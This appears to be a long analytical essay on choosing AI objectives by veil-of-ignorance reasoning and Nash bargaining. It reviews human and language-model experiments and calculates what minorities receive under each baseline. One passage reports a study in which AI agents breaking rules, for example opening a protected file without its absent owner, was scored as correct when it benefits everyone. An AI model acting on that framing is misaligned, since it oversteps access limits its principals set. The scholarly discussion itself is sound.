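Rawls's parties represent people who can form a plan of life and have a sense of justice, so none of them has to consider that they might be an animal. Including animals would greatly change the result, because farmed chickens outnumber people, and a chooser with an equal chance of being any human or farmed animal would be more likely to become a chicken than a person. Neuman suggests that, once AI agents have interests at stake, the veil may also have to hide whether one is human or artificial. He would still put human welfare first until there are stronger grounds for thinking that AI systems have moral standing.

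The parties cannot settle this question themselves, because their choice depends on who they could become, so somebody has to decide it before they choose.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Unlike the Nash solution, both rules for choosing behind the veil depend on the scale used for each party's utility. In the original example, multiplying the minority's utilities by ten makes uniformity worth (10, 10) and coexistence worth (8, 60), without changing how the minority ranks any gambles. The average is now 10 under uniformity and 13.2 under coexistence, so Harsanyi's chooser switches to coexistence. The lowest utility is now 10 under uniformity and 8 under coexistence, so the maximin chooser switches to uniformity.

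Harsanyi thought people could make these comparisons because they share a basic psychology and can imagine having someone else's tastes as well as their circumstances. This is plausible for hunger or physical pain, but it is much harder to say whether a traditionalist suffers more from the decline of their religion than a utilitarian does from the existence of factory farms.

Rawls avoided most of the problem by comparing primary goods instead of satisfaction. His measure has the same drawback as an equal endowment, because it gives two people with the same liberties and income the same standing even if one can achieve everything they value and the other almost nothing. The parties also need a way to decide who is worst off when one person has more income and another has more authority at work.

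The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their resources. This could be because each extra unit benefits them less than the last, or because every unit benefits them equally but they dislike risk. They would rank gambles the same way in both cases. In the second case, adding up utilities means adding the square roots of people's benefits, which favours the worse-off more than utilitarianism does. Harsanyi proved that society should maximise a weighted sum of certain numbers, but not that the sum is total well-being.

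A preference utilitarian can reply that these numbers represent what people pursue, and that this is what matters. The reply seems adequate if the AI's purpose is to satisfy people's values. However, Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. Weights of 1 and 10 satisfy its assumptions just as well as equal weights, so the designer still has to find a common scale.

### Attitudes to risk

Harsanyi considered maximin irrationally cautious. Rawls replied that the parties are cautious because their situation calls for it, like someone buying health insurance, and not because they have cautious personalities. They know nothing about their own attitudes to risk. Even a keen gambler should protect their basic liberties, because they might otherwise be born into a repressive society that bans gambling.

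This reply is convincing when a bad outcome would be catastrophic, but less so when the worst position is merely disappointing. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended an intermediate view that gives worse positions extra weight but still counts the better ones. In the two-option example, a chooser is sure of at least the minority's utility and has a 90% chance of the additional amount that the majority gets. A somewhat cautious chooser might count that chance as only 0.81. Uniformity is then worth 1 + 0.81 × 9 = 8.29 and coexistence 6 + 0.81 × 2 = 7.62, so the chooser still picks uniformity. If the chooser counts it as 0.6, the values are 6.4 and 7.2, and coexistence wins, as it does for any value below about 0.71.

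The veil does not determine the right degree of caution, so a designer who picks 0.81 or 0.6 is deciding how much protection minorities get. Evidence about actual people might help, although *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) found that attitudes to risk did not explain why participants behind a veil favoured the worst-off more often.

### Whether imaginary consent counts

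Ronald Dworkin, who proposed the shipwreck auction, objected in 1977 that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. The fact that someone would have agreed to sell a painting yesterday does not oblige them to hand it over today.

The usual reply is that the original position helps people discover what their own convictions imply, and is not meant to create obligations. Someone who already believes that wealth, race and religion are bad reasons for favouring anyone should accept the principles that follow once these facts are set aside. That answers Dworkin, but it limits the argument to people who share those convictions. A person who thinks that an AI should favour the true religion has not agreed to anything, and reasoning behind the veil gives them no new reason to. They might have a more self-interested reason if they are genuinely unsure who will hold power after very rapid AI progress.

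Another possibility is to rely less on imagined agreement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* compares AI systems to public-health officials and car designers, who make controversial decisions that people generally have good reason to accept. On this account, the decisions are acceptable because they are subject to indirect democratic oversight and supported by reasons that people can challenge. An AI could use the original position to produce such reasons, but people would still need a way to contest them.

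### Contractualist proposals for AI

*Contractualism* is the view that people should settle what to do by asking what they could agree to under suitable conditions. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) apply a version of it to AI in *A Matter of Principle?*. They reject the idea that an AI should simply follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless. These targets give too little guidance when several parties have competing claims, and they ignore the need to justify an AI's actions to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes.

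This resembles Rawls's idea that the result of a fair choice situation is itself fair. But participants in a real process know who they are. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that differences in power, expertise and access to information would give some of them more influence over how people design and use AI. An AI that reasoned behind a simulated veil would not face lobbying from the parties, though its developers could still influence the result by choosing what the veil hides and which principles the AI can choose from.

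In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems approximate the agreements that ideally rational people would reach, using methods that need few resources for routine cases and more resource-intensive ones when the stakes are high. In their main formalisation, the ideal agreement maximises the Nash product of everyone's gains over a "non-cooperative baseline". They hope that contractualism will stop some people from imposing their views on others. But they also compare each person's result with that person's best outside option. If this option means what the person could get with their present holdings, the comparison brings back the status quo baseline.

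A veil of ignorance is one proposed method an AI might use to approximate the ideal agreement. This is puzzling, because a veil without a fallback aims at a different result. In the example of 100 units, a chooser behind the veil with diminishing returns would want an even split instead of (80, 20). Using the veil would save effort, but it would also change what the AI is aiming for.

Their experiment, which did not test the veil, gave four language models 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule, such as by opening a protected file when its owner is unreachable. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models that followed rules did poorly on these cases. Models that simulated a negotiation got almost all of them right but generated the most text. Models that first decided which method to use fell in between on both measures. The researchers wrote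 the correct answers themselves, and an agreement that benefits everyone is much easier to find than one between people whose values conflict.

In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, two members of the same team, have since recommended changing to a version centred on impartial deliberation. This sounds closer to the original position than to a bargain between people with unequal outside options.

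Deliberation would also require more information than utilities contain. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a preference ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not why. The disagreement then looks like a difference in taste, even though each group has arguments that might change the other's mind. Harsanyi's chooser, who sees only utilities, would miss these arguments. *Full-Stack Alignment* lists contractualist models of moral reasoning among the alternatives to preference rankings, but describes them as still mostly theoretical.

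Neuman asks whether a language model could itself act as the impartial chooser. People cannot forget their class or religion, but a model has no wealth, nationality or childhood to forget, and it has learned from descriptions of many different lives. But affluent and well-connected people write more of the surviving text, so a model could favour their values without having any interests of its own. Neuman suggests testing for this with invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, whose size, income and health the researchers specify. If the model's choices change when the researchers give the same groups familiar racial or religious names, those choices depend on more than the groups' circumstances.

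## What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls expected choosers behind the veil to protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise the average. Both had ideally rational choosers in mind, so experiments cannot refute either of them, but they can show which rules ordinary people choose before learning how those rules affect them. These choices depend heavily on what the rule is about and which alternatives are available.

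### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies built around a tree-harvesting game. Each group had four players, three of whom were actually bots. The players' fields ranged from sparse to dense, and a larger harvest earned a larger bonus. An AI assistant could add to the harvest, and the participant chose which of two principles it would follow. One was to help the players with the worst fields, and the other was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields.

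Some participants knew their field when they chose, and the rest found out afterwards. Since the researchers assigned fields at random, a participant behind the veil could expect a larger bonus from the principle that collected more trees. Most of them still chose to help the worst-off (almost three quarters, according to a chart in DeepMind's summary of the research, Gabriel and McKee's *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023)). Participants who knew their field tended to choose whichever principle paid them more.

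Weidinger and colleagues report the difference between the two groups as odds ratios. A group's odds are the number of people in it who chose to help the worst-off divided by the number who didn't, and a ratio of 1 would mean the veil made no difference.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for repeating a choice that no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
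| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 | no significant effect |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | no significant effect | no significant effect |

If 75% of people behind the veil helped the worst-off, an odds ratio of 9.3 would mean that about 24% did so without the veil, and a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 54% did. The two large studies suggest that the effect is real but much smaller than the first study found.

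In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the outcomes but no written description of the principles. The study was small and could have missed a modest effect. Still, the word "disadvantaged" in the usual description may explain part of the pattern. Gabriel and McKee overstate the evidence when they write that the pattern held in all five versions of the game.

#### Whether the choices lasted

After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would want in another round. The most informative participants are those who had gained from their principle and would now lose by it. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among participants who had chosen to collect the most trees, only 29% with the veil and 33% without it kept their choice.

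Weidinger and colleagues see this as support for Rawls's idea that people will stand by what they choose behind the veil. The result may partly reflect who was in each group. Everyone in the informed group who faced this test had first picked the principle that benefited them more, so many of them probably never cared about it for its own sake. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to a principle.

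#### Fairness or caution

In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness or equality when explaining their choices accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political views. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally call the choice fair. Attitudes to risk were measured with a general questionnaire, which had no such connection to the choice.

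Study 4 also complicates the fairness explanation, because the veil still had an effect when participants knew that no one else would benefit. Better evidence for fairness comes from an earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite. People behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves, a difference that caution alone would not produce.

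No direct replication with human participants seems to have been done in 2025 or 2026. In an interview for Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called the research a proof of concept and said that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate procedures. The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, that they would like the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in other cultures.

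### A guaranteed floor

Participants in the harvesting game could choose between only two principles, so nobody could choose to guarantee a decent minimum and then maximize the number of trees. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had included that option in the experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the design and results for 34 groups of five university students.

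The students learned about four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, and maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. They first practised alone, choosing a principle and then drawing at random an income class that determined their pay. Each group then talked for at least five minutes and tried to agree unanimously on one principle, with more money at stake. If a group failed to agree, chance determined its members' payments.

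Twenty-three groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Only one chose to maximise the lowest income, one chose the highest average without a minimum, two chose to limit the gap, and seven did not agree. This fits the earlier criticism of the difference principle, that maximin loses much of its appeal once an alternative rules out intolerable outcomes. Some of Weidinger and colleagues' participants might therefore have preferred a guaranteed minimum to either principle they were offered. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing this.

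Two people could both endorse "the highest average with a floor" and still want the AI to do opposite things, because they could disagree about how high the floor should be. In the earlier example of 90 people with one value system and 10 with another, uniformity gave each member of the majority a utility of 10 and each member of the minority a utility of 1. The compromise gave them 9.5 and 5, and coexistence gave them 8 and 6. With a floor of 1, uniformity has the highest average. With a floor of 5, uniformity no longer qualifies and the compromise has the highest average. With a floor of 6, only coexistence qualifies.

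### When the veil favours the greater number

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, in which people who first reasoned behind a veil then made more utilitarian choices. The cases included a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation to a more or less effective charity. Huang and colleagues ruled out some other explanations, such as that thinking about probabilities or taking other people's perspectives would have had the same effect.

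The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose that killing one person would save five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the one is killed and a 1/6 chance otherwise. The worst-off person dies in both cases, so maximin ranks the two options equally, and the choice depends on how many people survive. In the harvesting game, by contrast, the assistant could improve the worst position while somewhat reducing the total.

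The veil also displaced different considerations in the two cases. A player who knows that their field is dense has a selfish reason to maximise the harvest, and the veil removes it. An outsider considering whether to kill one person to save five has no selfish interest in the answer, but may believe that killing is wrong however many people it saves. Imagining oneself as each of the six people draws attention to the chance of surviving and away from that belief. Someone whose value system forbids certain acts could therefore complain that the veil favours value systems that judge acts by their results.

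Concern for the worst-off and concern for the total sometimes favour the same choice. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked who should get a scarce ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, they had people choose a policy as if they did not know whether they were younger or older. This increased support for saving younger patients, and older participants went from opposing that policy to favouring it. Saving a younger patient usually saves more years of life, and the younger patient is also worse off in the sense of having lived fewer years.

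The size of the possible loss probably matters too. Teng, Wang and Yang read Rawls as saying that people behind the veil protect the least advantaged because losing primary goods would be so harmful. Weidinger and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus of at most £1.50, so they had little to lose in the worst field, which if anything makes their support for the worst-off more surprising.

### Dividing money and settling values

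In all these experiments, people agree about what is good. Everyone in the harvesting game wants trees, everyone in the income experiment wants money, and the patients want to live. The participants disagree, if at all, about who should get how much. A religious traditionalist and an animal-rights utilitarian also disagree about what an AI should try to produce, and no experiment described here asked people with such different values to resolve that disagreement.

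A veil-of-ignorance experiment involving religion would be hard to run. Experimenters can hide which field a participant has because they assign it by lot, but participants already know their own religion. They would have to imagine not having it, probably after a few minutes of instructions. Most of the harvesting studies took about 11 minutes in total.

A laboratory experiment by Michael Kurschilgen suggests that removing self-interest may leave disagreement about values intact, or even sharpen it. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* reports that some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before they acted. They behaved less selfishly, but their judgements of fairness moved further apart, in line with the ideals they already held. Learning what their peers had chosen did not narrow these differences. If this carries over to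 AI, it supports the earlier point that hiding only people's positions would not settle a dispute over values.

### Judging a compromise from outside

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States, without a veil of ignorance, to judge compromises in which they had no stake. Participants imagined a health department choosing among three proposals that would benefit three groups by different amounts, for example by cutting waiting times or the cost of a medical visit. In most cases, the proposal with the highest sum of benefits differed from the one with the highest product, which the Nash formula would select.

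In one case with three groups of the same size, one proposal saves them $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another saves each of them $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

When the rules disagreed and participants saw only numbers, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. Random guessing would give 33% for each. With charts, 67% to 76% of answers matched the product. More answers matched the product than the sum even when participants saw only a chart designed to make the sum easy to judge. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task, since when the rules agreed, only 42% of answers given without charts matched them.

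An even split like $51 each would also appeal to someone who dislikes inequality. Moore and colleagues therefore compared the product with maximin, and with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. People preferred the product's choice when it differed from either of these. For some sizes of penalty, though, the penalised sum and the product always gave the same choice, so we cannot tell from the data which of the two people had in mind.

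This is encouraging for the Nash formula, but it does not test the choice of baseline. Every group had the same low fallback, which Moore and colleagues set at 1. Nobody had to judge whether a group that already had 70 units deserved 80 of 100 because another group had only 10. The benefits were also in shared units such as dollars and minutes, which value systems do not have.

The choice between sum and product may also matter less often than the experiment suggests. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets of moral and social judgements. The two rules gave different results in 15% of cases in one dataset and in about 1% in the other two.

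### Language models in the original position

Deck and colleagues adapted Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil-of-ignorance experiment for groups of language-model agents, which they told to act like college students. The agents took turns speaking, voted by secret ballot and received imaginary money. The main test used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers then tried other models, and separately changed the language of the prompts.

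| Groups | Highest average with a floor | Highest floor | Highest average | Limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini models | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| English prompts | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin prompts | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish prompts | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

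The agents usually agreed with the students. The Gemini agents agreed with each other more often than the students did, and their individual rankings moved further towards the group's decision. Their consensus is weak evidence that a principle is fair, because consulting several similar models is more like consulting one person several times than consulting several people with different lives.

The other rows are more worrying for anyone who would let a model choose the rule. Nearly half of the Chinese models' groups chose to maximise the lowest income, while none of the Gemini groups did. This difference may have nothing to do with China, since the experiment used only three Chinese models and they differ from the others in many ways. With Spanish prompts, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, and a rule for billions of people should not depend on the language of the prompt. Deck and colleagues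 do not know what causes these differences.

*Fairness Behind the Veil*, a 2025 workshop poster by Dong, Ma and colleagues, found similar variation among four smaller open models. Each model chose among societies with a high-income and a low-income group, without being told which group it would join. Incomes were $100,000 and $10,000 in the most unequal society and $40,000 for everyone in the most equal one. All four models avoided the most unequal society, although it has the highest average income ($55,000) if the two groups are equally likely. Microsoft's phi4 consistently chose full equality, while two others accepted moderate inequality.

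The models' answers changed when Dong and colleagues added the chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. DeepSeek's r1 now chose the most unequal society in 33 of 100 trials. phi4 chose full equality with high mobility every time, although there is no higher group to move to when everyone earns the same. The model may have picked options based on how fair they sounded rather than what they meant.

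In these tests, the veil is only a sentence in a prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why that can fail. The researchers compared the decisions models made with and without details such as race, gender or the user's opinion in the prompt. Models that saw the details could not accurately reproduce the decisions they made without them. Instructions meant to correct this did not help, and sometimes made things worse. A designer who wants an AI to choose behind a veil should therefore withhold the information instead of asking the AI to ignore it. Designers can withhold facts about the people involved, but not whatever values the model absorbed in training.

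Neuman proposes tests of where a model's apparent impartiality comes from. Researchers could give a model no identity, then a particular one, such as a rich employer, and then put it behind a veil, telling it its chances of each position in some versions but not in others. A model that reasons about its position should respond to those changes, while one that has only learned to sound fair may respond mainly to the word "fairness". Neuman would also compare models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. If concern for the worst-off appears only afterwards, it probably comes from the developer's choices about how an assistant should behave, so putting the model behind a veil would reproduce the developer's view of justice.

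## What a minority receives under each baseline

A baseline that doesn't depend on present wealth can still leave a small group with very little. Suppose 20% of people hold a minority value system and own 5% of the resources, while the other 80% hold a majority value system and own the rest. Everyone wants the AI to devote resources to their own value system, and neither group objects to how the other uses its share.

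A value system's satisfaction is the square root of the share of resources devoted to it, so a quarter of the resources produces half of full satisfaction. Each person's utility is the satisfaction of the value system they hold. If the minority's value system receives a share s of the resources, each member of the minority has a utility of √s and everyone else has √(1 − s).

### The same minority under every baseline

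Under the status quo baseline, the minority can already spend 5% of the resources on its own values, and the majority can spend 95% on its own. Any other division would make one side worse off, so the minority stays at 5%. Under an equal endowment, the minority starts with 20% and stays there for the same reason.

Someone behind a veil of ignorance who has an equal chance of being each person, and who wants the highest average utility, maximises

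0.2 × √s + 0.8 × √(1 − s)

Increasing the minority's share s raises the first term at a rate of 0.1/√s and lowers the second at a rate of 0.4/√(1 − s). These rates are equal at the best division, so √(1 − s) = 4√s. Squaring gives 1 − s = 16s, so the minority gets 1/17 of the resources, or about 5.9%.

At the random-dictator point, the minority has a 20% chance of controlling everything, which is worth 0.2 to it, and the majority's chance is worth 0.8. The minority would be equally satisfied with 4% of the resources for certain, and the majority with 64%. They can therefore agree on any division that gives the minority between 4% and 36%. If every person has the same bargaining weight, the Nash solution maximises

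(√s − 0.2)^0.2 × (√(1 − s) − 0.8)^0.8

and the best s is about 9.8%. The worst-outcome baseline replaces both fallbacks with zero, which raises the minority's share to 20%.

Maximin makes the majority and the minority equally satisfied, so each gets half. A chooser behind the veil of ignorance who is equally likely to hold either value system, regardless of how many people hold it, also picks an even split.

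The results change if satisfaction is linear, meaning that it equals the share itself instead of the square root.

| Baseline | Minority's share, square-root satisfaction | Minority's share, linear satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5% | 5% |
| Veil, equal chance of being each person, highest average | 5.9% | 0% |
| Random-dictator point | 9.8% | 20% |
| Worst-outcome baseline | 20% | 20% |
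| Equal endowment | 20% | 20% |
| Veil, maximin | 50% | 50% |
| Veil, equal chance of holding each value system | 50% | any division |

The status quo and the equal endowment give the same results in both columns because the parties have nothing to trade in either case. Maximin also stays the same, since equal satisfaction still requires equal shares.

The random-dictator result doubles with linear satisfaction because neither side would give anything up to avoid the lottery. The minority's 20% chance is then worth exactly a certain 20%, the majority's 80% chance is worth a certain 80%, and no deal improves on these for both sides. With square-root satisfaction, the minority's chance is worth only a certain 4%, a fifth of its average share, while the majority's is worth a certain 64%, four fifths of its average share. In the donor example from Lloyd, one theory lost out because it was more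 cautious than the other. Here both sides have the same attitude to risk, but the minority loses out because it is less likely to win the draw.

By contrast, the average-utility veil gives the minority less under linear satisfaction than under the square root. Under the square root, the first few units make a large difference to the minority, so the chooser always gives it something. Under linear satisfaction, a unit adds the same amount to either value system's satisfaction, but the majority has four times as many people, so the chooser gives it everything. A chooser with an equal chance of holding each value system would instead expect 0.5 from every linear division and have no reason to prefer one.

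Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin found the same pattern in *Fair mixing* (2017), which models a group dividing time or money among options that each person either likes or dislikes. Maximising total utility ignores minority opinions. Maximising the product of utilities, or giving each person control of an equal fraction of the decision, guarantees that a minority with identical preferences and 10% of the votes likes how at least 10% of the time or money is spent.

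Maximin treats a group of people with the same views as one person, so the outcome doesn't change if some of them don't vote, as long as one does. In the present example, the minority would still get half the resources if it were only 0.1% of the population. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) therefore describes the rule as fair to individuals but not intended to be fair to groups.

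### How a veil can hurt a small group

The average-utility veil has no power bias, since the minority would get 5.9% regardless of its wealth. But that is less than a third of its share of the population. If it held 10% of the resources today, it would do better under the status quo.

The chooser imposes this loss for a small gain in average utility, which is about 0.825 when the minority has 5.9% of the resources and 0.805 when it has 20%. The minority's satisfaction is 0.24 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

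Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004), in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, describe a related problem with differences in ability. Bob has a disability and needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to be equally well off. If both are risk-neutral, a chooser with an equal chance of being either gives Andrea everything, because she gets more from each dollar. With square-root utility, Bob gets one third of the wealth. Dworkin's insurance scheme also gives him one third. Only strong risk aversion would give Bob more than Andrea.

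A large value system resembles Andrea because resources devoted to it benefit more people. The result therefore depends on the assumption that everyone who holds a value system benefits from everything spent on it. That is plausible for a moral aim such as protecting wilderness. If people instead cared only about resources for their personal use, with the same square-root utility, the average-utility veil would give everyone an equal amount, and the minority would get 20%. Maximin would also give the minority 20%, down from 50% under the original assumption.

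Moreno-Ternero and Roemer accept that the veil is impartial but conclude that justice also requires solidarity. The rules that satisfy their conditions equalise some combination of wealth and welfare. They range from equal wealth, which would give the minority 20% here, to equal welfare, which would give it 50%.

The minority's share also depends on whether members of the majority agree with one another, even if the minority's own size and values stay the same. Suppose the 80% consisted of four denominations of equal size, each wanting resources for its own purposes. With square-root satisfaction, the minority would receive 20% under the equal endowment, the random-dictator point, the worst-outcome baseline and every version of the veil in the table.

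### Details inside a baseline

Choosing a veil or a lottery only partly determines what a minority receives. The next table keeps the minority at 20% of the population and changes one detail at a time. Satisfaction levels off faster with the logarithm and the negative reciprocal than with the square root.

| Baseline | Detail | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|
| Veil, highest average | Satisfaction equals the share | 0% |
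| Veil, highest average | Square root of the share | 5.9% |
| Veil, highest average | Logarithm of the share | 20% |
| Veil, highest average | Minus one divided by the share | 33% |
| Random-dictator point, square root | Equal chances and bargaining weights for each person | 9.8% |
| Random-dictator point, square root | Equal chances for each person, equal weights for each value system | 18% |
| Random-dictator point, square root | Equal chances and weights for each value system | 50% |

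The average-utility veil can give the minority nothing or a third of the resources, depending on how quickly extra resources lose value. By comparison, switching from the random-dictator point to an equal endowment raises the minority's share from 9.8% to 20%. A minority told only that an AI's objectives would be chosen behind a veil of ignorance would therefore know very little about what share to expect.

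Behind the veil, a minority receives its population share if satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources. It receives less if satisfaction levels off more slowly than the logarithm, and more if it levels off faster. It is hard to say which of these cases fits real value systems. A community that wants to preserve its way of life may need only a limited amount of land, while someone who wants as many happy beings as possible may value the millionth galaxy as much as the first.

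What a minority receives could also change over time. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people who bargained today might be satisfied with goods whose value to them falls quickly as they get more. Once they were very rich, they would want further resources for purposes where more always helps. Behind the average-utility veil, a minority might therefore do much better if the AI used people's present satisfaction curves than if it used the curves they would have after decades of growth.

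### Four kinds of minority

So far, both sides have wanted more resources. Minorities that want something else can get very different results from the same baselines. The first three minorities in the table below have 20% of the people and 5% of the resources, and they face a majority whose satisfaction is linear in its share. The fourth has 45% of the people but 2% of the resources, and both sides again have square-root satisfaction. The veil column shows the outcome with the highest average utility, given an equal chance of being each person. The Nash solutions are weighted by population.

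| Minority | What the figure measures | Status quo | Equal endowment | Random-dictator point | Veil, average | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap demand | Satisfaction | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% | 98% |
| Single issue | Chance of getting its rule | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole-world demand | Chance of getting its way | 1% | 4% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Poor but numerous | Share of resources | 2% | 45% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

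#### Cheap demands

Suppose the minority needs only 2% of the resources to get everything it wants, and its satisfaction rises steadily up to that point. A religious community that wants to keep one region of the Earth might be like this. Forethought gives a larger-scale example, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, total utilitarians get all the other galaxies within reach, and each group comes very close to its ideal future.

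An equal endowment serves this minority best, because the minority then owns more than it needs without having to persuade anyone. The status quo serves it equally well here, but only because the minority holds 5%. If it held 0.5%, the status quo would meet only a quarter of its needs.

The average-utility veil also meets the demand, because each unit raises the minority's satisfaction fifty times as fast as the majority's. But very small groups lose this advantage. A minority with 1% of the population would get nothing behind this veil, while an equal endowment would give it half of what it wants.

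The minority does poorly under the random-dictator point because it wants so little. If it won the draw, it would take 2% of the resources and, assuming it broke ties in other people's favour, leave 98% to the majority. The majority's fallback is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.996, so it will give up at most 0.4% of the resources in a deal, a fifth of what the minority wants.

If the minority would instead leave the remaining 98% unused, the majority's fallback would fall to 0.8 and the Nash solution would meet the whole demand. Considerate tie-breaking resembles a rule that Aziz and colleagues recommend, in which each person supports whichever of their favourites is most popular with others. They show that this rule never gives less total utility than breaking ties by drawing further names. The rule is sensible if somebody actually holds the lottery, but using it as a fallback weakens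 the bargaining position of anyone who is easy to please.

A smaller problem with the equal endowment is what happens to the 18% that the minority does not need. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George could spend his savings on a car or on malaria nets. Common-sense morality permits either. A more demanding theory requires him to buy the nets but has nothing to offer in return, so Kaczmarek and colleagues accept both choices. The Nash solution is stricter because it must be on the Pareto frontier, which means the majority gets the surplus. If people actually owned their shares, the minority might leave the surplus idle.

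#### One issue that matters most

Forethought suggests that a minority concerned about the welfare of digital beings could secure large improvements if everyone else would lose little from them. Suppose that nine tenths of the minority's utility depends on a rule against creating digital minds that suffer, and the other tenth on its share of resources. Suppose also that the rule would make the majority's resources 4% less useful to the majority.

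Every baseline except the status quo leads to the rule. Under the random-dictator point, the majority has a fallback of 0.8 and gets 0.96 if it accepts the rule, so it gains far more from a deal than it loses by conceding. Under the status quo, its fallback is 0.95, so it would gain only 0.01 by accepting the rule. The Nash solution then gives the minority a 25% chance of getting its way. These results fit a general condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive for two options. A party with little weight can win outright if the other side would lose much less by conceding than by having no deal.

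Starting from an equal endowment, the minority gives up its entire 20% of the resources in return for the rule, although about 3.3% would have been enough to compensate the majority. Behind the average-utility veil, it also gets the rule and no resources. Under maximin, it gets the rule and 5.7% of the resources.

The baselines give different results if the rule greatly burdens the majority. If it made the majority's resources 30% less useful, someone maximizing average utility behind the veil would reject it. The Nash solution would give the minority a 67% chance of getting the rule if bargaining started from the worst-outcome baseline, 31% from the random-dictator point and 15% from an equal endowment.

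These figures put both sides on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. If the minority really cared ten times as much, the average-utility veil would adopt even the expensive rule. The Nash results would not change, because multiplying a party's utilities by a positive constant does not affect them. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as an advantage because someone who gives almost no credence to a religion that values saving one soul astronomically more than saving a life does not have to let that religion dictate every decision.

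Under maximin, caring more about a rule can reduce a minority's chance of getting it. If the minority's utilities ran from 0 to 10, it would need only about an 11% chance of the rule to be as well off as the majority, and maximin would give it no more than that. If the minority cared just as much because it would suffer without the rule, with utilities far below zero, maximin would adopt the rule for certain. The average-utility veil is therefore the best baseline for an intensely concerned minority if someone can measure how much people care on a common scale. Without such a scale, the worst-outcome baseline gives the minority the best chance of a rule that burdens others heavily.

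#### Demands on the whole world

Now suppose the minority is satisfied only if the AI shapes the entire future its way, which would leave the majority with nothing. Like Dev, who wanted a whole area of land to stay wild, the minority can use its own resources only for trade. With an equal endowment as the baseline, the majority starts with a utility of 0.8, so it can gain at most 0.2 from a deal. The Nash solution gives the minority one fifth of that 0.2, which is a 4% chance of getting its way. With the status quo as the baseline, the chance is 1%.

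The random-dictator point gives the minority a 20% chance, because the minority's fallback already includes a chance of controlling everything. The worst-outcome baseline gives it the same, and no other baseline does as well without a common scale. Maximin would raise the chance to 50%, if the chooser compares people's prospects before the draw. After the draw, one side has nothing whoever wins, so a maximin chooser who looked only at final outcomes would be indifferent. The average-utility veil always sides with the majority. (If the minority wanted to harm others, its 20% chance would be a serious danger.)

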